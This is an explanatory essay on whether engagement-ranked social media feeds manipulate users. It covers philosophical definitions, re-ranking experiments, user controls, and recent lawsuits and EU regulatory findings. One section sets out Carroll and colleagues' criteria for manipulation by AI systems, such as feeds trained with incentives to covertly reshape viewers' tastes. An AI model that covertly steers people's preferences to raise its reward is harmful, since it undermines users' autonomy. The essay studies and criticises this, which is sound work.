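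Graff may be too pessimistic about companies, since Instagram's internal targets for daily minutes show that Meta intended people to spend more time on the app. But the definition requires an intention to get that time by exploiting weaknesses, which the targets don't show. For the regretted clips, the designers' intentions can therefore substitute for the feed's only if the designers knew where the extra minutes were coming from. The designers are even less likely to have planned one viewer's taste for cruel pranks.

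*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests other substitutes, including a product's purpose and a system's foreseeable effects. Relying on foreseeable effects turns the question into one of negligence, and Graff does this deliberately. On his view, a company wrongs its users if it predictably puts their autonomy at risk and could avoid doing so, whether or not anyone calls this manipulation. He compares it to exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong even if a particular person never becomes ill. On this comparison, the company's state of mind matters much less. However, scientists have measured the risk from asbestos well, while the evidence on feeds is consistent with both serious harm and very little.

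### Influence that ignores people's reasons

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden. One of his examples is Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter favours posts that stir up partisan feeling. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still ends up resenting the left. Klenk also points out that requiring manipulation to be hidden would, oddly, mean that a car salesman hasn't manipulated a buyer who sees through his appeal to pride, even if he behaved exactly as he would have with a more trusting customer. Susser and colleagues can reply that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. That seems right for the salesman but is less convincing for Marianne, because the attempt to provoke her succeeded.

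Klenk instead proposes that people manipulate when they try to get someone to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons for it. For example, a notification is manipulative if the app's makers would have sent it whether or not it gave users a reason to open the app.

This version still requires someone with an aim. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk replaces intention with function, so a system without a mind can manipulate people. A recommender system can have the function of holding attention even if no employee intended each of its effects. YouTube's "watch next" suggestions count as manipulative because the system selects them for their effect on viewing, not to show people reasons to watch.

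The comedian's pause helps the audience see what is funny by giving them time to form the expectation the punchline breaks. On Klenk's account, the pause isn't manipulative if the comedian chose it for that reason. Planting two friends in the audience to laugh on cue would be manipulative, since the comedian would do it whether or not it helped anyone understand the joke. All three feeds are manipulative if they select clips only by predicted engagement, even though the endorsed clips may have been well worth watching, because that isn't why they were selected.

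Klenk accepts that his definition is broad enough to cover much ordinary selling and some parenting, and he denies that manipulation is always wrong. His position is consistent, but it makes calling a feed manipulative a much weaker criticism. If a feed that delights its users is as manipulative as one that ruins their sleep, critics need another way to explain what is wrong with the second.

Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2024), in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, offer a narrower account that also doesn't require intentions. They imagine an Instagram engineer who wants to show people interesting videos. The engineer's algorithm detects that extremist propaganda holds the attention of both sympathisers and people it horrifies. They think the algorithm manipulates these viewers because its behaviour tends to bypass their rational decision-making, and it behaves that way partly because of this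 tendency.

The requirement about explanation rules out accidents. In another of their examples, Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a diner who looks like his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The diner hasn't manipulated him, because the effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the diner looks that way, whereas the propaganda is in the feed because of its effect.

This account can separate the endorsed clips from the regretted ones. The regretted clips count as manipulation if the feed shows them partly because they keep people watching longer than they would have rationally chosen. Graff objects that nobody can reliably explain why a neural network chose a particular clip. But a company doesn't need to explain each choice, because the breaks that Kleinberg and colleagues suggest would show which kinds of clip keep people watching when they would rather leave.

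### Four criteria for AI systems

Micah Carroll and David Krueger, whose simulations showed how feeds might change their users, also worked on defining manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four properties that a definition might use, without claiming to have settled on a definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a diagram of how the system's choices affect its reward. If a path from the choices to the reward passes through the viewer's future tastes, the system has an incentive to change those tastes. A feed rewarded for visits over several months has such a path, but a feed rewarded only for tonight's response to one clip does not.

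**Intent.** A system has intent, in this sense, if people can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective. Researchers could test for this by changing how users respond and seeing whether the system adapts to keep its influence over them. Carroll and colleagues stress that intent of this kind doesn't imply consciousness or excuse the designers. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, value the criterion because it separates a systematic pattern from chance.

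**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them is an unreliable way to measure it, because they may misunderstand the system or agree with whatever the question suggests.

A system harms someone if they would have been better off without its influence, but it is hard to determine what would have happened otherwise. Zhu and colleagues define manipulation as any significant change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues reject this definition because people change anyway, often for the better.

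A training incentive can't fully replace intent as a test for manipulation. A system may never discover the behaviour that its training would reward, and an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by luck. Some products are also meant to influence people. Software that chooses the order of maths exercises would be useless if it weren't designed to change what students believe. Incentives are still worth examining, because Carroll and colleagues expect them to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn, and designers can change them.

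These criteria were meant for software, but the comedian has both a motive and a plan, and so meets two of them more clearly than most feeds do. However, Carroll and colleagues regard influence that people know about and meaningfully accept as persuasion, so by their definition the comedian is not manipulating the audience. The endorsed clips involve an incentive and perhaps some covertness, but no obvious harm. The regretted clips also involve harm, although a feed that scores one clip at a time may do little planning.

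Whether the acquired taste counts as manipulation depends on how the company trained the feed. A feed that planned months ahead to make the viewer like cruel pranks could meet all four criteria. A short-sighted feed could drift to the same result without any incentive or plan to change tastes, and the viewer wouldn't notice any difference.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Four criteria (Carroll and colleagues) |
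|---|---|---|---|
| Comedian's pause | No | No, if it helps people get the joke | No, because the audience knows and accepts it |
| Clips the viewer endorses | Only if somebody meant to exploit a hidden weakness | Yes | Doubtful, because there is no clear harm |
| Clips the viewer regrets | Same as for endorsed clips | Yes | More likely, but intent may be missing |
| Acquired taste for cruel pranks | Only if somebody intended it | Yes | Depends on the training and on what counts as harm |

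The accounts differ mainly over what makes manipulation objectionable, and so over how to fix it. If the problem is secrecy, a company could fix it by telling people what the feed is doing. On Klenk's account, telling them wouldn't help unless the company also changed why the feed shows the clips it does.

### Wants that a person would endorse

People who object to manipulation often say it damages autonomy. On a common view, people act autonomously when they act on wants they would endorse on reflection. Susser and colleagues divide autonomy into the ability to think a choice through and act on it, and values the person recognises as their own. They require only that the person could, in principle, reflect on a swipe and approve of it, not that the person does so every time. By this standard, the prank viewer who would approve of the first twenty minutes but not the second hour acts autonomously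 only in the first twenty minutes.

Graff adds that people's choices should fit together over time. He imagines Alice, who plans to spend her free evenings learning French. Her feed shows her friends at parties until she feels left out, then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets. One concert does little harm, and she may have a good reason to go. But if this happens most weeks, her evenings no longer follow any plan of her own. The same could be true of the endorsed clips, since someone might be glad of each evening's viewing and still be dismayed a year later that they never learned French.

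Manipulation may not always reduce autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether a feed reduces autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument by Sarah Buss that manipulated people still make their own choices. She adds that courtship involves a good deal of manipulation that an autonomous person might well accept.

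### When the feed has shaped the reflection too

Suppose the viewer who once disliked cruel pranks now says, in a calm moment, that they are glad to have discovered them. They seem to meet the standard for autonomy, but a year ago they would have objected. A year of videos in which the victims laugh along may have changed the viewer's idea of what is cruel as well as what is funny.

Graff describes the same problem in theories that look only at whether a person's attitudes agree with each other. Harry Frankfurt's account, for example, ties freedom of will to whether people have the desires they want to have. The standard counterexample is a wife whose upbringing taught her to put her husband's interests first, and who sincerely wants to. Her attitudes may agree because the same upbringing produced them.

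Giving the earlier self a veto would be no better, because it would also rule out welcome changes, such as a teenager discovering jazz.

Philosophers such as Gerald Dworkin and John Christman hold that a preference is a person's own only if the process that formed it met certain conditions, whatever the preference is for. A company could apply a rough version of this test by telling a viewer, for example, that the feed showed them forty cruel pranks in March because they had finished two, and kept going because they kept watching. If the viewer isn't bothered, there is good reason to think the taste is their own, but there is less reason if they feel tricked.

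A person judging how the feed steered them has still been changed by it. But a year of watching pranks seems more likely to alter someone's sense of humour than their opinion of being steered, so their view of the steering is probably better evidence than their view of the pranks. Other philosophers restrict what people can autonomously want, ruling out a choice to be enslaved, for instance, but such restrictions are little help in judging whether a taste for pranks is autonomous.

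Another reply is that it depends on whether the viewer could have resisted. Carroll and colleagues object to covert influence partly because people can't refuse what they don't notice. If the viewer knew what the feed was doing, could easily have skipped the pranks and chose to watch, the taste looks more like their own. But a gradual change over a year is hard to notice, even if each prank is easy to skip. Marianne's example shows that noticing may not be enough. Klenk also warns against making the target responsible for preventing manipulation.

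Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how they want a feed to influence them, then asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. Someone might ask for a feed that gets them interested in mathematics and be pleased when it works. Approval both before and after would be strong evidence that the change respected their autonomy. If the answers conflict, it would make sense to ask a third time after a few months off the app. A viewer of prank videos, for example, would have given the first answer before knowing what they would get out of the pranks, and the second while the feed was still supplying them.

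### What sets feeds apart from the rest of culture

Defenders of these feeds can object that all culture shapes attention and taste. Parents choose a child's first jokes, and friends decide which films to quote. Nobody develops a sense of humour without outside influence. Susser and colleagues accept most of this, since they think people learn from the society around them what it means to choose independently. A feed also has to put something at the top.

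The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument about cafeterias, that influence is unavoidable, with the example of a crowded subway car. A passenger can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him miss an interview. Similarly, a feed has to show posts in some order, but that doesn't justify choosing an order because it exploits tired people. This reply doesn't show that feeds are worse than television, whose schedulers also choose programmes to keep people watching, but critics point to several differences between the two.

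One factor is personalisation. Graff cites a Facebook document leaked in 2017, as do Susser and colleagues. According to the document, the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed" or "defeated". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. A close friend can also tell when someone is feeling low, but Graff argues that a decent friend is selective about acting on it, while software trained on engagement will use any mood that increases engagement. But critics can overstate how much feeds can infer about people. On Jester, for example, individual taste added very little to the predictions of joke ratings.

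Feeds also adapt quickly. A comedian adjusts to an audience within seconds, but to the whole room at once, and only until the show ends. A fashion in comedy takes months or years to spread, which gives parents and critics time to argue about it. A feed can adjust to one person hundreds of times in an evening, and nobody else sees the result, so friends have little chance to remark on the change.

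Opacity is a less distinctive feature, because few people could explain exactly how their friends influenced their sense of humour. Susser and colleagues argue that people stop noticing technology once they are used to it, but Mouritsen's interviewees knew that TikTok's algorithm chose their videos, which is different from knowing why a video appeared when it did. Facebook's explanations of its advertisements have the same gap. In Graff's example, Facebook told a user that an advertisement for bath bombs reflected their interest in personal care, but not why it appeared at that moment.

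The strongest difference is that platforms can compare versions of a feed on millions of people, while users can't run the comparison themselves. Carroll and colleagues note that companies have little reason to help outside researchers who might find manipulation. Comedians test jokes too, but the audience is in the room and can refuse to laugh. Feeds are not the only private experiments, since casinos and supermarkets can also test their customers this way.

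One-sided testing also makes the other differences harder to correct. If a friend sends too many cruel pranks, the viewer can ask why and compare experiences with other people who know the friend. To find out how a feed has affected their tastes, the viewer would need to know how those tastes would have developed with a different version of the feed, and only the company can run that experiment.

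## Do other rankings and user controls work?

Researchers can run a small part of that experiment without the company, by building their own feed or by altering an existing one before it reaches the user's screen. Several have done so since 2024, and platforms have meanwhile added controls that let people say what they want to see. A remedy has to change what people see, and people have to like the result, while a company will also want to know whether they use the app less. Few studies measure all three.

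### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky is a social network much like Twitter, but it lets outsiders write feeds for it. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) used this to control every step of the ranking. They recruited 2,000 American users, all Democrats or Republicans, and randomly gave each one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. They surveyed them every week and collected about 20 million posts.

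One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, favouring posts that were popular across Bluesky and similar to ones the person had liked. A second showed the newest posts first. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", also used predicted engagement, but it moved constructive political posts up and moved political posts down if they were toxic or if their author had already posted more than five times that day.

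The engagement-based feed amplified moral outrage and political content most. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, these were roughly 37% higher than in the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% higher after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the figure of nearly 80% probably describes outrage. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one.

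It also contained slightly fewer constructive posts, although the formula rewarded them. People who post many times a day write more toxic posts than others but also more reasoned political arguments, so moving their posts down removed some of both. William Brady, who led the study, told Kellogg Insight that the researchers were "not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself". That doesn't fit the formula, which relies on Google's software to rate posts as toxic or constructive. A platform that copied this feed would have to defend those ratings to its users.

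After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. The researchers also asked how interesting the posts were, but neither university account mentions an improvement in those ratings.

The engagement-based feed made people think that their own side disliked the other side more. But it also made them underestimate other users' tolerance of toxic posts. Their estimates were about five points lower, on a 100-point scale, than those of people with the chronological feed. Brady suspects that this is because toxic posts attract visible objections. The diversified feed made people's estimates of tolerance higher and more accurate. None of the feeds detectably changed how extreme people's views were on six political issues.

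Brady also said that the diversified feed did not bore people into leaving, but the experiment barely tested this. Participants had to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so it is not surprising that logins did not differ between the feeds. The dropout rate was 17.2% with the diversified feed, 19.7% with the engagement-based one and 21.8% with the chronological one, differences that could easily be due to chance. With about 600 people per feed, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about six percentage points or more, and losing 6% of its users would seriously hurt a platform.

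### Five rankings for six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives a better idea of how rankings affect how much people use social media, because participants could scroll as much or as little as they liked. Stray and colleagues altered people's desktop feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Two of their five rankings only reordered posts. One moved up comments that showed qualities such as curiosity or compassion, and the other also moved down insults and outrage. Two more replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and the other with posts that defied stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position. The last added news from 95 reputable outlets.

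| Outcome, all five rankings combined | Change compared with the platforms' own ranking |
|---|---|
| Gap between feelings towards own party and the other, out of 100 | −1.5 points |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Reported experiences on the platforms | slightly worse |
| Wellbeing and news knowledge | no detectable change |

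The gap in feelings between the parties has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the new rankings reversed about two and a half years of that growth. In a shorter experiment on X, moving hostile and antidemocratic posts down for ten days also warmed people's views of the other party (Stanford University, 2025), by 2.1 points according to Stray and colleagues.

The title of the Stray paper promises less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", but engagement held up only on X, not on Facebook or Reddit. The changes in time spent were tiny, at 12 to 22 seconds a day, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, so some participants may have used their phones more, where the ranking was unchanged. The extra time on X is also hard to interpret, because people may have enjoyed the feed more or may have scrolled further to find what they wanted.

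The slightly worse experiences suggest that users may not welcome a kinder feed. They don't necessarily contradict the Bluesky result, because the two studies changed different things. Three of the five rankings added posts that users hadn't asked for, and we can't tell from the combined figures whether those posts caused the complaints. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by re-ranking tweets according to what readers said they wanted, but nobody used the resulting feed day to day.

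### Telling TikTok to stop

Participants in these experiments had their feeds re-ranked for them. Users who want to change the ranking themselves have to use the controls the platform provides, and Kaplan and colleagues tested how well two of these work on TikTok. For each of three subjects (cooking, fitness and sports betting), an automated account searched for the subject, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching only those on the subject. By then the subject made up 38% to 45% of the feed. In the feed of an account with no such history, 8.5% of videos were about cooking and 1.5% were about each of the other subjects.

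The researchers then copied the account's viewing history to several new accounts, so that they could behave differently from the same starting point. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not Interested". That last share was no longer clearly different from the share for an account that had never shown an interest in cooking. The button worked even though these accounts watched each video before pressing it.

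Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment five times for each subject. After showing dislike for the subject for 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching it while others kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse when the accounts that went back got significantly more videos on the subject than those that kept rejecting it.

| Subject | "Not Interested" beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
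|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

It is debatable whether a relapse counts as a failure. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may want them again, and a feed that kept hiding them would be annoying. But someone trying to give up betting videos is likely to watch one in a weak moment, and the software can't distinguish a lapse from a change of mind.

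The audit measured persistence over two hundred videos, about half of what a typical user of the Chinese platform receives in a day, so the accounts had not been rejecting a subject for very long. They were also far more persistent than people because they rejected every video on the subject, and they had no other interests that could take its place. Many real users say the button doesn't work, and Kaplan and colleagues accept that a statistically clear drop can still fall short of what a user expects. Because the accounts were automated, the audit couldn't measure whether users would prefer the new feed.

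### The bedtime reminders that kept people up

A well-meant change to a ranking can have the opposite of its intended effect, as the Chinese platform's celebrity campaign shows. The campaign gave bedtime reminders a one-off boost in some users' feeds, and Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the boost with 100,000 who were not.

During the campaign week, the eligible group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. For someone who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, 2.18% is a little over two minutes. The increase in total use shrank to around 1% once the campaign ended and disappeared after six weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. People who never opened the app at night showed no change, which suggests the boost caused the increases.

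Most of the eligible group never received a reminder. If the whole effect came from those who did, their late-night use must have nearly doubled. That is a remarkable result for one video under thirty seconds long, and other researchers should try to replicate it before anyone relies on the exact figure.

The rest of the feed also changed over the following eight weeks. The share of recommendations rose 3.9% for games and 2.5% for anime, and fell 2.4% for books and 1.3% for current affairs. Subjects that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds tended to gain most. People also watched a larger proportion of what the app offered them in almost every category. Luo and colleagues see this as evidence that the software had become better at matching people with videos. They also consider whether the reminders acted only as advertisements for celebrities, though advertising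 alone would not explain why the software began recommending different subjects.

Nobody asked these users whether they were glad of the better matches or would rather have gone to sleep. The company had wanted less late-night use but got more, which is also good for its income. A platform could avoid some of this by showing bedtime messages outside the feed, or by excluding people's responses to them from training. It would also need to keep measuring for weeks after the campaign, because a test that ended with it would have missed the lasting changes.

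### Asking viewers while they scroll

Barua and colleagues built Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, to draw out people's reflective preferences and keep the feed from drifting back. A viewer names a subject and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". As they scroll, Compass asks them about uncertain cases and uses the answers to refine its description of the subject. If someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it suggests adding games to the avoid list.

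Compass removes unwanted videos before they appear. When fewer than 6% of the videos from the past 48 hours match a subject the viewer wants, it searches for suitable ones, then watches and likes them in a background tab, which YouTube's software records as signs of interest. If the feed still doesn't change, Compass inserts videos itself. Imitating a viewer with more self-control is a clever way to influence a system that learns mostly from behaviour, but it depends on YouTube continuing to allow it.

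The researchers gave Compass to eight people and a simpler version to seven others, who had to open a separate page to change their preferences or update their feed. Over ten days, each person used YouTube Shorts in up to five half-hour sessions.

| | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching what the person asked to see more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
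| Times each person refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

People who used Compass also felt more in control of their feeds. They rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but the study had so few people that those two differences could be due to chance. Compass was no better than the simpler version at keeping out subjects people wanted to avoid, perhaps because both versions filtered them.

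The comparison of refinements is the most useful finding because it concerns a weakness of nearly every control platforms offer. One person with the simpler version forgot it existed and called it "out of sight, out of mind". Even people who had stated their preferences almost never went back to correct them, although their feeds matched those preferences less well.

The study can't show whether people would keep using Compass for months, or whether they would spend less time on YouTube, because the researchers set the length of the sessions. They recruited participants through personal connections, paid them $80 each and mainly sought people aged 18 to 24. Participants used computers, but many people watch short videos on a phone in bed, where a question about their goals may be less welcome.

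### Typing a request into Instagram

Platforms have begun to offer something similar themselves. Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" in the United States on 10 December 2025, according to Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). It shows users a summary of the interests the software has inferred from their Reels activity and lets them add their own. A month later, Instagram extended it to everyone who uses the app in English. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that users can also list things they want to see less of, but can't ask for fewer ads.

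Meta's *User Control* lists this feature alongside several others, including a Facebook tab for friends' updates, "Dear Algo", and custom feeds on Threads, its rival to X. These options go further than the "Not Interested" button, because a person can describe a whole subject at once instead of rejecting videos one by one. Seeing the list of inferred interests is also useful, because it may include some that the prank viewer didn't expect.

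Outside researchers do not appear to have published a test of "Your Algorithm", and Meta doesn't say in its description how much weight a typed request has against what the person goes on to watch. That weighting is important for someone who asks for fewer pranks and then finishes every one that still appears. Kaplan and colleagues' method would work well for testing it. Researchers could give several accounts the same history of watching pranks, type "fewer pranks" into one, have another skip them and leave a third alone. They could then have the first account start watching pranks again and count how many videos passed before the request stopped having any effect.

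Even a control that works perfectly won't help people who don't use it. Barua and colleagues cite research which found that people rarely use the controls inside feeds, and that only a small fraction of users on platforms with custom feeds ever build one. Instagram's break reminders had the same problem when teenagers had to switch them on. Controls suit people who know what they want and are willing to say so repeatedly, while everyone else depends on the default ranking.

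### What a better ranking costs the company

A platform that changes the default will want to know how much use it would lose. Meta's revenue was $64.6 billion in one quarter of 2026, so if revenue fell in line with use, each 1% drop in use would cost it almost $650 million a quarter.

Some evidence suggests that platforms lose engagement when they change their feeds. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram with chronological feeds, and hiding toxic posts cut the time they spent on Facebook and the number of ads they saw there. But these changes are crude, because chronological feeds drop personalisation and hiding toxic posts doesn't try to replace them with anything better. When feeds stayed personalised but favoured different posts, the losses were much smaller. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, time spent rose or fell by only seconds a day, and Facebook's demotion of borderline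 nudity slightly increased people's interactions.

A test's length matters as much as its design. Cunningham and colleagues reported tests at YouTube and Facebook in which the effect on use reversed after months or years. Stray and colleagues think users take about three months to adjust to a change, so their six-month experiment probably measured a settled effect on the people in it. It could not measure what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed and authors began to write for the new ranking.

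Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better ranking cuts each person's daily use by 2% but lowers the share of users who quit each month from 3% to 2.9%. After t months, total use by the original users, compared with what it would have been under the old ranking, is

0.98 × (0.971 / 0.970)^t

This reaches 1 after about 20 months. The company would need roughly four and a half years to recover all the use it had lost up to then. A two-week test would show only the 2% loss. To detect the change in quitting within a month, the company would need about 450,000 people in each group, which a large platform could easily manage. It could therefore find out whether a better ranking makes up for the lost use, but its managers would have to accept worse figures for more than a year.

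Brady thinks that companies may soon have less to lose by moving away from short-term engagement. He told Kellogg Insight that people have begun to use social media less than they did the year before, and that concentrating on short-term engagement will bring "diminishing returns". If he is right, keeping users over the long term will matter more than getting a few more minutes from them now. But a company under pressure could also respond by pushing harder for those minutes.

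Jason Burton and his colleagues found in an experiment that simple changes to a ranking affected the beliefs people formed. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, they expect platforms to hesitate if other rankings threaten their business model, and suggest that regulation may be necessary. Competition gives some support to the case for regulation. When researchers hid toxic posts, people spent most of the time they saved on other sites. A company that improves its feed alone may lose users to rivals that don't, and could lose fewer under a rule that applied to all of them.

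## What courts and regulators have done

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields companies from legal responsibility for what their users post, so a general rule can't easily forbid platforms to show particular posts. For the same reason, people who say that feeds harmed them have sued over design features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications.

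If the prank viewer sued YouTube because a prank was cruel, the company could answer that somebody else made the video. That answer would not help if the viewer sued because autoplay kept starting new videos at one in the morning, since YouTube built autoplay. Ranking is harder to classify. Choosing what to show people is much of what a publisher does, so a company can argue that a complaint about its ranking is really about the posts.

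European law treats a feed's design as a risk that large platforms have to manage, so a regulator can act against a platform that manages the risk badly without proving that the feed injured a particular person.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury returned the first verdict in the thousands of American lawsuits over addictive design. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, report that her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications for her addiction. Because of Section 230, the jurors had to disregard the content she had watched.

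The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It decided that they knew their platforms' design or operation was dangerous to minors, or likely to be, and failed to give adequate warning. It awarded KGM $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

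Few later cases have reached a jury. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers with test cases settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district due for trial settled with all the companies. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, with two teenage plaintiffs, began on 28 October. Meta settled with both that month, after TikTok and YouTube had done so, leaving Snap as the only defendant.

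New Mexico has won two cases against Meta. The first, over harm to children's mental health and safety, ended in August with a judgment of nearly $1 billion. The second led to a $25 billion penalty in October, but concerned privacy and hate speech, not the design of feeds. Meta says it will appeal against that penalty.

### Meta's settlement with the states

The federal trial in Oakland, where Mosseri defended Instagram's break reminders, ended in its second week. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed a settlement between Meta and 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on 26 August 2026. News reports put its value at $17 billion or $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments listed in the court documents.

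| Payment | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed instalments | 11,657 |
| The states' legal and investigation costs | 75 |
| Separate complaints about user data shared with third parties | 459 |
| **Guaranteed total** | **12,191** |
| Ten further instalments, if rivals meet certain conditions | 5,024 |
| **Maximum** | **17,215** |

Meta's own figure of about $18 billion seems to include a separate deal with Texas, worth more than $1 billion according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement.

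The new rules cover only teenagers. Meta must limit their combined use of Facebook and Instagram to two hours a day, unless a parent allows more, and lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m. by default. Videos of at least 22 minutes and messages don't count towards the limit. Meta must also show a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, add pauses once a teenager has spent 60 and 90 minutes on the apps that day, and hide like counts by default.

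The settlement changes the feed itself much less. Meta must offer teenagers a chronological feed of accounts they follow, but the personalised feed remains the default unless the teenager or a parent changes it. Autoplay also stays on unless someone turns it off. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the chronological option. It must then offer the choice within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and again every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off.

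Meta may not preselect either answer, so the choice is a fairer test of what teenagers want than Instagram's opt-in break reminders were. If many teenagers choose the chronological feed, Meta will find it harder to argue that they prefer its ranking. But outsiders may never learn how many choose it. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), an independent auditor will report to the states, with public summaries, but Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute expects the underlying data to stay confidential.

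If Snap, TikTok and YouTube become bound by equivalent rules, Meta will have to apply stricter limits, allowing teenagers at most an hour a day on each app and locking them out from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. It would also owe the further $5.02 billion if its most profitable rivals took on comparable payments. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Their agreement could cost Meta billions, but it would also make Meta less likely to lose teenagers to apps with looser limits.

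### What these cases show about cause and effect

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm to KGM. It did not have to decide whether social media was the main cause of her problems, or whether it causes depression in general. Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and two dissented throughout.

Meta blamed KGM's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had watched an average of about one minute a day of Shorts, its endlessly scrolling format. That weakens the claim that endless scrolling on YouTube hooked her, although she had used the site's other videos for years before Shorts existed. The jurors had to infer from testimony what would have happened without Instagram. The 70% and 30% are shares of legal responsibility and don't measure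 how much of her illness each app caused.

One person's case is also weak evidence about the average user. KGM told the jury that she was on social media "all day long" as a child, so her case is compatible with the small average effects that large studies tend to find. Cases that reach a verdict are not a random sample either, because the parties settle many of the others.

The settlement is weaker evidence of harm than the verdict, since Meta denied the states' allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Even a company that expected to win might have settled. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that Meta told the court the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts considered unlikely, if not impossible. If the real risk was a tenth of that, $140 billion, a 9% chance of losing that much would be an expected loss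 of $12.6 billion, which is more than the guaranteed payments.

The companies' own records could provide much better evidence. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which showed that the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old boy who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death can't show whether the changes would have protected him. But if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with other users could show how much the changes reduced exposure and, with suitable health data, harm.

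### The European Commission's findings

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) explains the two most relevant articles. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess each year whether their design could seriously harm people's physical or mental wellbeing, among other risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

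In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, made three preliminary findings about the design of feeds. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, and the company can reply before the Commission decides. If the final decision goes against a company, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

| Finding | What the Commission objects to | Changes it suggests |
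|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 6 February | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender system |
| Instagram and Facebook, 10 July | The same four features | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make the recommender system less engagement-oriented |
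| TikTok's "For You" feed, 6 November | Repeated recommendation of similar videos | Rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, improve user controls and test the algorithm regularly |

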